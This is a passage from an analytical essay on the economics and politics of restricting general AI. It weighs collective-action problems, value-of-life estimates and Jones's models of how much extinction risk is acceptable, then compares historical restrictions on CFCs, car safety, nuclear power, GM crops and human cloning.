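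The 10% figure comes from Jones's 2023 paper, where he chose it as a generous assumption about AI's effect on growth. American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. The tax estimate is also generous, because governments rely heavily on taxing wages. If machines replaced workers, governments would need new taxes on the owners of the machines, and would have more unemployed people to support in the meantime.

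### Are the costs really concentrated?

Restrictions would hurt far more people than just shareholders. More than a billion people use general AI assistants. If each gets $100 a year more in value than they pay, together they would lose $100 billion a year without them. Everyone might also miss out on cheaper goods. Jones puts American consumption at about $56,000 per person, so a 1% fall in prices would be worth $560 to each American and $190 billion to the country.

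These losses could exceed the companies' profits, so "concentrated costs" poorly describes the total cost of a narrow-only policy. The phrase still reasonably describes who has a reason to fight the policy, because someone who would lose $660 a year is as tempted to free ride as someone who would gain a little safety. Users would lose less if the policy capped AI above the abilities of today's assistants, since they would keep what they have and miss only improvements they had never tried.

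Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, doubts that there is much of a collective-action problem. He accepts that competition makes companies move faster, since a slight lead or lag can decide whether a company makes enormous profits or goes bankrupt. But he does not think competition pushes AI much faster than society as a whole should want.

He points out that slowing AI can also have diffuse costs and concentrated benefits. When a government restricts AI through export controls, tariffs or regulation, he argues, people all over the world bear the cost of slower progress, while the political rewards, such as public credit and influence, go to the few policymakers and lobbyists behind the restriction.

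He also argues that developers already have good private reasons to avoid recklessness, because they bear much of the risk themselves. If AI killed everyone, they would die too, and if it went well, they would become very rich. Most seem to him to be ordinary executives who want profits and market share, rather than people who would accept a high chance of death for power over their rivals.

Barnett argues that if AI companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would race ahead while lobbying for international rules that bound all of them. He knew of no such lobbying when he made the argument, and inferred that the companies may not want collective restraint. He thinks the real dispute is about facts and values, because some people put the chance of extinction lower than others do, or care more about longer lives and greater wealth.

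Critics of AI development often invoke the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead if any one of several actors is optimistic enough to start it. Barnett replies that this is a problem only if the project is harmful. If it is beneficial, giving regulators a veto creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic of them can block it.

He is right about the political rewards, though politicians can also win credit by attracting data centres and promising growth. His claim about developers' own risk is weaker. Suppose an executive would make $100 million by releasing a system early, but doing so would raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point. She faces the same added risk as everyone else, but if she would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of her own death, she still comes out far ahead. If 340 million Americans would each pay the same, their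 combined loss is $34 trillion, of which hers is a tiny part.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe the same gap from the company's side. A company pays the whole cost of a safety measure but cannot capture all of its benefit, so it invests too little in safety. Competition widens the gap, because an executive who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system next month may conclude that her own release adds almost nothing to the danger.

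The lobbying test is somewhat persuasive, because Olson's theory implies that a handful of companies should be able to organise for a rule they all want. But they might stay silent because they doubt that foreign rivals would obey it. Some AI companies have asked for limits since Barnett proposed the test, so its result is now less clear. A developer that wants a slowdown also may not want a ban. It might welcome an extra year or two for safety testing and still think that general AI's benefits outweigh a 10% chance of disaster.

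If Barnett is right about the underlying disagreement, a policy of allowing only narrow AI could fail even if everybody found it easy to organise, because too few people thought the danger great enough to justify the loss.

### What a lower chance of catastrophe is worth

Governments use the "value of a statistical life" to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which is roughly the figure American agencies use. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this value by asking people directly, or by observing how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs and what people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms.

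The same method gives a value for safety from AI. The value to one person is the fall in their chance of death multiplied by $10 million, and the total value is that amount multiplied by the population.

| Cut in the yearly chance that everyone dies | Value per person, per year | Value to 340 million Americans, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
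| 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) | $100 | $34 billion |

Running the calculation in reverse shows how much a ban would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. If a narrow-only policy cost the average American 1% of output, or $850 a year, it would break even by cutting the yearly chance of universal death by about 1 in 12,000. If it cost 10% of output, it would need a cut of about 1 in 1,200. Someone who thinks general AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next twenty years would conclude that a ban that works could easily meet either target, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million would conclude that no ban could meet either.

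The benefit of a ban may therefore be diffuse without being small. At the top of the table, each person's gain is larger than many households' yearly tax bill. People would still have almost as much reason to free ride, because one person has so little influence on whether a ban passes. If an evening of letters and calls had a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome, it would be worth a tenth of a cent for each year the ban lasted to someone who gained $10,000 a year from it.

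These values are limited because they come from people's choices about small risks to individuals, and the method treats the end of humanity as a very large number of separate deaths. The method also fails if the risk is large enough, since someone without $5 million cannot pay that much to escape a 50% chance of death.

### How much danger would be worth accepting

Multiplying a risk by $10 million says nothing about what people would get in return for taking it. Jones put both sides into one model in his 2023 paper. In the simplest version, society runs a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year consumption grows by g and everyone faces a chance δ of extinction. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

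g / δ > v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption was about $40,000 in the paper's figures. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, g / δ is 10 and society should start. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

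How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra money falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much satisfaction as the one before. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

With risk aversion of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% risk. With risk aversion of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, having taken a 2% risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is only 5, and the average American should never start. Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

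In this model, poorer people should accept more danger because extra money would improve their lives more. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5, and should be willing to start running an AI with a 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse. On these grounds, the rich have more reason than the poor to support a ban, both within and between countries, even though they own most of the shares.

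A second version of the model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. General AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds and raises growth from 2% to 10%. If U₀ is people's welfare without it and U₁ is their welfare if it succeeds, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is

1 − U₀ / U₁

The limit is 4.9% with risk aversion of 2 and 1.9% with risk aversion of 3. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because money can add only so much to a life.

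Medical gains raise the limits far more than financial gains do. If general AI also halved the death rate, the limits would rise to 29.0% and 26.5%. Extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty, just as a fourth television is worth much less than the first, but an extra decade of life keeps most of its value. A lower death rate also offsets the danger directly, because both are chances of dying.

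Jones compares a world that has the AI with one that gets none of its benefits. But a policy that allowed only narrow tools would still deliver some of the medical progress. The limits below come from his formula with this narrow-only world as the alternative, assuming that growth is still 2% and that the narrow tools pose no danger.

| Share of the fall in death rates that narrow tools would deliver | Highest acceptable risk from general AI (risk aversion of 2) | Highest acceptable risk from general AI (risk aversion of 3) |
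|---|---|---|
| None (Jones's own result) | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Half | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| All | 4.3% | 1.6% |

A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites in his 2025 paper, found a median estimate of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, depending on the wording of the question. A risk that high would justify banning general AI if narrow tools could deliver all the medical gains, but it would be worth taking if the tools could deliver only half. Aguirre's claim that tools can provide most of what people want from AI therefore matters about as much to the economic case as the size of the risk does.

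Some of the formula's simplifications favor a ban, and others favor development. It assumes that a ban would remove the danger completely, although developers in other countries might continue. It also compares only building general AI now with never building it, and Jones notes that waiting until the technology is safer might be better than either. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people would think extinction much worse.

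Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison and reach a much stricter answer. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth and transformative AI that takes over the economy, brings 30% growth and might kill everyone immediately. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% yearly discount on future welfare, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. With risk aversion of 1, however, the planner accepts an immediate risk of about 45%.

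The 0.28% figure deserves less weight than its precision suggests. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which would put that minimum at about a dollar a year. On that assumption, people already enjoy more than 99% of the satisfaction that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have almost nothing to gain by taking the risk. If survival cost $500 a year, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%. The planner also gets no benefit from longer individual lives, the factor that mattered most in Jones's model.

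A few political leaders and chief executives would probably decide whether to release a general AI system, and Growiec and Prettner think these people's careers suggest an unusually low fear of existential risk. Society could therefore take a risk that the average person would refuse.

### Paying for safety without a ban

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop general AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% to Americans. In response, they gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

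Society should not necessarily spend that much, because the money might do little to reduce the risk. Jones calculates the best share of output to spend by multiplying three things: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. Suppose a 1% rise in spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size, the risk is 1%, and the rest of a life is worth 180 years of consumption. Then society should spend about 1.8% of its output (0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018).

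The full model uses more optimistic assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk. In the main case, general AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that Americans should spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

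Since nobody knows the right assumptions, he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the danger was 8.1% of output. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the danger was very small or the spending hardly reduced it. In 65% of runs it was at least 1% of output, which is roughly $290 billion a year for the United States.

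Jones's two papers support a narrow-only policy less strongly than one might expect from the large sums. A 1% chance of extinction falls below every limit in the table above, so society should go ahead with general AI and spend heavily to make it safer. A ban is better only if the danger is several times larger or safety spending cannot reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with risk aversion of 1, the planner in their model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to escape a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the planner's economy grows by 30% a year, so after nine years the remaining eighth would be more than people consume today.

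Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States government could justify under its existing spending rules. They expect a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion. AI safety research and governance would take up to $10 billion of that, and most of the rest would go on pandemics. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that the programme would cut the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

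Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion. If the same share of 330 million Americans died, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

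The United States would gain from this programme even if every other country paid nothing, which makes the world's governments a privileged group in Olson's sense. Shulman and Thornley also consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile if several countries shared the cost, so it would depend on an agreement between them.

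These estimates do not measure the losses from a ban. Taxpayers fund research grants and disease monitoring but can still use any AI they like. A policy that allowed only narrow AI would need larger benefits to justify it, because society would also give up all the medicine and growth that narrow tools could not supply.

### The ill, the old and people not yet born

Averages do not show the conflict between people who can wait for general AI and those who cannot. Jones (2025) presents a stark version of this conflict in a set of slides, in which each person dies from cancer or from AI and only the total risk matters.

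A man might have a disease with a 50% chance of killing him within five years. If general AI would cut that to 20% but had a 5% chance of killing everyone, it would raise his chance of surviving from 50% to 76%, so he should want it. A healthy 25-year-old woman might have a 99.5% chance of surviving the same five years without general AI and at most a 95% chance with it.

If ten years of safety research would reduce the danger from 5% to 1%, she can also wait for the smaller risk and still have most of her life ahead of her. With that delay, the man would probably die before the cure arrived. A healthy 80-year-old is in much the same position as he is, because she has fewer years to lose in a catastrophe and less time to wait for treatments that might extend her life. Both may still oppose the gamble if they have grandchildren. Jones's models use an average person, so they don't estimate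 how large these differences are.

People not yet born are in no such hurry, and they have the most to lose from extinction. In Jones's 2025 model, the best level of safety spending is 15.8% of output. It rises to 29.5% when he adds one future generation, the same size as the present population, and counts a newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of an average adult.

Giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution. In Jones's 2023 paper, with risk aversion of 2 and AI that makes everyone infinitely rich, this extra weight lowers the acceptable chance of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too, and a planner who cares about them all will accept an enormous risk to secure that. This result assumes that only general AI can provide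 the medical gains. If narrow tools also halved the death rate, Jones's formula would put the limit at about 0.35%.

A long delay would also do future people little harm. Someone born in 2150 will hardly mind whether general AI arrived in 2035 or 2065, as long as it did not kill their ancestors. A permanent ban could harm them greatly if safe general AI turned out to be possible. Their interests therefore fit Aguirre's conditional ban better than a race or a permanent ban.

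Future generations cannot vote, donate or lobby for policies that would protect them. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government could not keep a policy that treated the loss of those generations as an overwhelming moral disaster. Most voters would reject it, because it would justify higher taxes, less medical care, the loss of new technologies that might cure disease, and almost any other sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in risk. They recommend basing spending mainly on what present citizens would pay to protect themselves, plus anything extra those citizens would pay for their descendants. They estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025, and that this share of the benefit, about $517 billion, is enough by itself to justify their programme.

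## Past restrictions on technologies: who organised and who won

Governments have restricted several technologies that companies wanted to sell, even though rules that help everyone a little at a few companies' expense should rarely pass if Olson is right. Some supporters of limits on AI treat these restrictions as precedents. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes that a single international body do all the most advanced AI development, cites the treaty that ended most production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

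### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a theory that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Thinner ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts worldwide, so almost everyone had a small stake in a restriction, while a few chemical companies had a large one. DuPont, the biggest, held 50% of the American market and 27% of the world market in 1985, according to Smith (1998).

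*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts how DuPont at first resisted restrictions on CFCs, warning that industries connected with them contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they threatened health. Shoppers acted before Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a household products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other brands followed. The Environmental Protection Agency banned CFCs in most aerosols three years later.

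The aerosol campaign also reduced demand for CFCs, which left DuPont with less profit to defend. American factories could make far more CFCs than customers wanted, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. Smith puts DuPont's after-tax operating income from CFCs at 1.6% of sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s. CFCs made up only 2% of the company's total sales.

DuPont still fought further rules. In 1980 it helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and users. When political pressure eased, DuPont stopped funding research into alternatives, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

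In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. DuPont said in a 1986 statement that it had thought there was time to wait for research, because the theory predicted only gradual depletion. Its own scientists now found that rising production would thin the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested, and its managers expected strict American rules. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), this decision destroyed the industry's united front.

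Maxwell and Briscoe think profit had a lot to do with DuPont's support for restricting CFCs. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. Those customers had little reason to resist, because CFCs accounted for a small part of the price of their products. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs. A substitute that cost ten times as much would add $9 to the price, or 1.5%.

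DuPont's executives maintained that they had simply followed the science. In 1986 the ozone hole and the profit motive both gave the company reason to change its position, so the change alone does not show whether their account was true. The research budget is better evidence. DuPont cut it when the threat of regulation faded and, according to Smith, did not raise it to the company's normal level until 1988, after governments signed a treaty.

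In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by 2000. Nobody yet had a finished replacement for the most important uses. Company officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* thought substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away. The large producers' belief that they could make substitutes was enough for the agreement to go ahead.

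In March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). An international team then reported that ozone over some densely populated parts of America and Europe had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, the company announced that it would stop. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Montreal Protocol with halting 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

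### Could narrow AI be the substitute?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes leaving most current AI development alone, much as the Montreal Protocol let people keep their refrigerators. If narrow tools could replace general AI as easily as new chemicals replaced CFCs, the companies with the most to lose from a ban might come to support it.

DuPont gave up a minor product with thin margins and expected to earn more from the replacement. Alphabet is more likely to be in that position than OpenAI, which depends on general models.

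The replacement also has to do the same job. A refrigerator that uses a newer chemical keeps milk just as cold. A hospital could replace a general assistant with separate tools for reading scans, transcribing consultations and scheduling operations, but its staff would have to do any work those tools didn't cover. Customers who buy general AI because it can do almost anything would notice these gaps.

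A general AI company that thought a ban was coming might still move into narrow tools early to get ahead of its rivals. DuPont changed sides only once it expected regulation anyway, so many AI companies would probably follow its example only once the threat of a ban was credible.

DuPont's plan also went less well than the company had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a new DuPont chemical, and Congress taxed the extra profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs. One group of CFC substitutes still damaged the ozone layer and another contributed to global warming, so governments later restricted both. If general AI were restricted, dangerous narrow AI tools would likewise need their own limits.

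### Car safety and the investigation of Ralph Nader

President Lyndon Johnson said that 50,000 people died on American roads in 1965 (*Remarks at the Signing*, LBJ Library, 1966). That was about one American in 4,000. Safer cars would benefit nearly everyone a little, while four big carmakers would have to redesign their products.

Engineers already knew how to make cars safer. Ford had marketed a car with many safety features in 1956, according to a history from the US Department of Transportation, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, argued in a 1959 article that the means were well known. The companies could build safer cars in the same factories as the dangerous ones, and for ten years the main obstacle was that nobody made them do it.

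Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He attacked carmakers in general and General Motors' (GM's) Chevrolet Corvair in particular. The book drew modest attention in Congress at first. Early in 1966, GM sent private investigators to search Nader's personal life for something to discredit him as a witness. This caused a furore when it came out, according to the Pop History Dig, a popular-history website. GM's president apologised at a Senate hearing in March, and the book became a best-seller.

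The Senate passed a safety bill by 76 votes to 0 on 24 June, as Voteview's *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 335* records. The House passed its version by 371 to 0 in August, and Johnson signed the law on 9 September. Under it, the federal government set safety standards for every new car.

This is entrepreneurial politics, in Wilson's terms, but Nader did not do it alone. According to Lecker (2021), Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Senate's Commerce Committee, ran the hearings. Johnson had also proposed a safety bill a few days before the scandal broke. GM's behaviour therefore did more to strengthen the law than to start it. This fits the legislative history from the University of Delaware, which describes the final law as much stricter than the administration's first draft. GM had set detectives on Nader, and voters could judge that even though most could not judge the design of a rear suspension.

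The law also restricted carmakers less than a ban on general AI would restrict AI companies. Carmakers could still sell cars, and because they all had to meet the same standards, each could raise its prices to cover the cost without losing customers to the others.

Carmakers fought the detailed rules for decades. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, part of an advocacy site that collects industries' warnings about regulation, quotes Lee Iacocca, who later ran Chrysler, telling President Nixon that shoulder harnesses and head rests were "complete wastes of money". GM urged officials to drop a requirement for devices, such as airbags, that protect people automatically, and Ronald Reagan's government dropped it in 1981. By then the public had an ally in insurers, which had money at stake because they paid for crashes. State Farm and other insurers persuaded the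 Supreme Court to overturn the decision in 1983. Carmakers did not have to put airbags in every new car until the late 1990s.

The law passed ten months after Nader's book came out, but airbags didn't become universal until about thirty years later. Nader sued GM for invasion of privacy and used the settlement to fund new consumer groups, which could keep watching the regulators after the public had lost interest.

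### Nuclear power

The hoped-for benefits of nuclear power were as diffuse as those of safety from AI. Each household might save a little on electricity, and everyone would breathe less coal smoke, though nobody could tell whose life the cleaner air had saved. People living near a proposed reactor had a more definite concern, and in the 1970s many of them joined with environmental groups to oppose it. But rich and well-organised companies backed nuclear power, so Olson's theory does not explain why it stalled.

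American utilities ordered 259 reactors between 1955 and 2005 and cancelled 124 of them, nearly half, according to *Nuclear fallout* (2010), a blog post that tallies the orders. Only 15 of the cancelled reactors were under construction. *Cheap dreams, expensive realities*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group long critical of the industry, claims that companies abandoned half of the first generation of plants during construction, but the tally suggests that this is wrong.

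The dates suggest that financial problems contributed to this collapse at least as much as opponents, who often get the credit or blame. By the end of September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Inflation had made it hard for them to raise capital, and they expected to sell less electricity than they had planned. These delays and cancellations came more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which turned many Americans against nuclear power.

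Regulation and protest probably made the later problems worse. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip) compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in America after Three Mile Island and much more gently elsewhere. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) concludes from such differences that America's rising costs resulted from policy choices, and adds that China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800% in two decades. The comparison weakens the idea that reactors must become more expensive, but it does not isolate the effect of protest, because countries also differed in their reactor designs, utilities and building experience.

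Delay gave opponents unusual power over nuclear plants, because a utility has to spend nearly all the money before it sells any electricity. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest for a finished plant, each year of delay costs it $200 million. A local group that spends $1 million on lawyers and wins a one-year delay imposes a cost 200 times its own. On Long Island in New York, a utility spent nearly $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant, which had never operated commercially.

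Utilities could burn coal, and later gas, instead of building reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse, which made reactors, also sold equipment for coal and gas plants. They lost a promising line of business without losing their customers, so they had less reason to keep fighting. Coal smoke killed far more Americans than reactors did. A restriction can leave the public worse off if its supporters pay too little attention to what will replace the restricted technology.

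America never banned nuclear power, and reactors still produce about a fifth of its electricity. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the Watts Bar 2 reactor in Tennessee started up 43 years after construction began. A slow licensing system could restrain general AI in a similar way. If the department that Sanders and Casar propose took years to grant a charter, investors would have to keep paying for data centres they could not use as planned.

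### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union (EU) began to authorise genetically modified (GM) crops in 1996. Monsanto, an American company that sold soya modified to survive the company's weedkiller, expected Europeans to accept them. Ann Foster, its spokeswoman in Britain, told campaigners that "people will have Roundup Ready soya, whether they like it or not", according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*.

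European shoppers had almost nothing to gain from genetically modified crops. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, cites an estimate that if every farmer in the world adopted them, the price of maize would fall by at most 4.9% and that of soybeans by 1.7%. If maize accounts for a tenth of the price of a box of cornflakes, the box would become about 0.5% cheaper. Even a slight worry about health outweighed that saving. Many Europeans also distrusted their regulators, particularly in Britain, where ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease.

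Campaigners focused on supermarkets. In 1998 the British chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products (Greenpeace, *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say "No!" to Genetically Engineered Products*). By March 1999 some of the largest food retailers in the EU had also rejected GM foods, according to Coss (1999). In June several governments, led by France and Greece, pushed through an unofficial moratorium on new approvals. The moratorium lasted until the EU had adopted the world's strictest labelling and tracing rules in 2003.

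A shopper who doesn't buy GM cornflakes avoids eating them, whatever anyone else does. Her choice also puts pressure on the supermarket, so a boycott of GM food doesn't have to overcome free riding. A boycott of general AI would have to, because someone who cancels her subscription to an assistant faces the same chance of catastrophe as a neighbour who keeps his.

Bernauer argues that the campaign split the industry. Seed companies needed GM crops, but a supermarket could buy ordinary soya and had good reason to fear losing customers to a rival that switched first. A few large chains dominated European food retailing, so persuading a handful of them changed most of the market. American retailing was less concentrated, Americans were less worried, and seed companies, farmers and food makers stayed united. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, also treats industry structure as a main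 reason for the European movement's success. Schurman and Munro draw a sharper contrast in *Targeting capital*, reporting that the British movement effectively closed the market to GM products while a similar one in America had a negligible effect.

The EU's structure helped opponents of GM crops. After officials approved a type of GM maize in late 1996, Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned it within their borders. Different rules in each country threatened trade inside the EU, so governments that supported GM crops repeatedly accepted stricter rules across the EU. Bernauer calls this "ratcheting up".

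Tiberghien and Papic (2006), in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, reject the idea that interest groups drove European GM policy. They think small players, such as Austria, campaigners and groups of regions, exploited a deadlock between the EU's institutions. Their evidence comes mostly from 2004 to 2006, after supermarkets had abandoned GM ingredients, so it explains why the restriction was so hard to loosen better than it explains how the restriction began. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the result to unusual circumstances and treats it as a rare victory for consumer groups in the EU.

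Much of the visible cost fell on people who could not vote in Europe. Bernauer put the losses of American seed companies and exporting farmers at several hundred million dollars a year. Few European farmers had planted GM crops, so few had anything to give up. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 and won its case in 2006, but European governments kept resisting new approvals. European research also suffered, with field trials of GM crops falling by 87% between 1998 and 2003, according to Mitchell (2003), *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*.

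The Europeans who fought genetic engineering in farming accepted it in medicine, a contrast Herring draws in *Opposition to transgenic technologies*. Insulin from engineered bacteria keeps people with diabetes alive, and they would have resisted losing it. People who use general AI also value it, so it is harder to restrict than engineered soybeans, which shoppers could not tell from other soybeans.

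### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in people would have meant miscarriages and badly deformed babies. Within weeks of the announcement, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed an agreement to prohibit it. In 2001, after a court found a gap in British law, Parliament took less than three weeks to make reproductive cloning a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

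Hardly anyone had a financial reason to oppose a ban on human cloning, because no company earned money from it. Most infertile couples could use donated eggs or sperm and in vitro fertilisation instead. The best-known advocates of cloning included Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity. Supporters of a ban had little organising to do, because churches, medical associations and ethics committees already existed for other reasons.

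In America, a proposed ban on cloning babies also threatened research that companies and patients wanted. Scientists hoped to clone embryos to study diabetes and Parkinson's disease, without ever starting a pregnancy. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted by 265 to 162 to ban cloning for either purpose. Biotechnology companies and patients' groups opposed the ban on research cloning, while many opponents of abortion would not support a bill without it. The Senate never passed either the full ban or one that allowed research, and America still has no federal law against cloning a baby, although about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they opposed cloning babies.

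Britain banned reproductive cloning but allowed research on cloned embryos under licence, so the ban threatened almost nobody. The contrast with the United States supports Becker's prediction that exemptions weaken opposition, though religious conviction contributed as much as money to the American deadlock.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Who paid | Who gained | Who organised | Substitute | Outcome |
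|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Chemical companies at first, then users in small amounts | Everyone exposed to ultraviolet light | Environmental groups and officials, later DuPont | Similar chemicals, not yet on sale | Almost complete worldwide phase-out |
| Car safety in America | Carmakers, then car buyers | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | Nader and a few senators, later insurers | Safer cars from the same companies | Law in 1966, then decades of dispute over the details |
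| Nuclear power in America | Reactor makers, utilities and people who breathed coal smoke | People who feared accidents, and sellers of coal and gas | Local and environmental groups | Coal, later gas | No ban, but utilities cancelled nearly half their orders |
| GM crops in Europe | Seed companies and American exporters | Shoppers who wanted to avoid the crops | Campaigners, then supermarkets | Ordinary crops | Moratorium in 1999, strict labelling from 2003 |
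| Human reproductive cloning | A few infertile couples and would-be cloners | Children who might have been born with serious defects | Governments, churches and scientists | Donated eggs and sperm | Bans in many countries, but no federal ban in America |

Several restrictions came before people had invested much in the technology. Governments banned reproductive cloning before it had an industry, the EU stopped approving GM crops before most of its farmers had tried them, and utilities cancelled most of their unwanted reactors before construction began. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy a technology once it exists and its benefits are clear.

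Carmakers and CFC producers had invested for decades, but they could keep most of their business under the restrictions. General AI is at a more awkward stage because companies have already spent heavily on it but have yet to earn most of the profits they expect. Even a cap set above today's systems would come after they had paid for many of the data centres. As with the Shoreham nuclear plant, companies can spend the money and still not get permission to use what they built.

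Five cases are too few to show how often diffuse interests win, and these are well known largely because they ended in restrictions. Other cases look less encouraging. Doctors had linked cigarettes to lung cancer by the 1950s, and companies still sell them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* also cites the end of leaded petrol, but America did not fully ban it for cars until 1996, about 70 years after doctors first warned that the lead could poison people.

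Causes that arrived together, such as the ozone hole and DuPont's poor profits, are also hard to separate in hindsight. The essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protest raised the chance of Europe's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, but the chance of stricter international rules on CFCs by only 1 to 10. These are one writer's judgments, and no data could confirm them.

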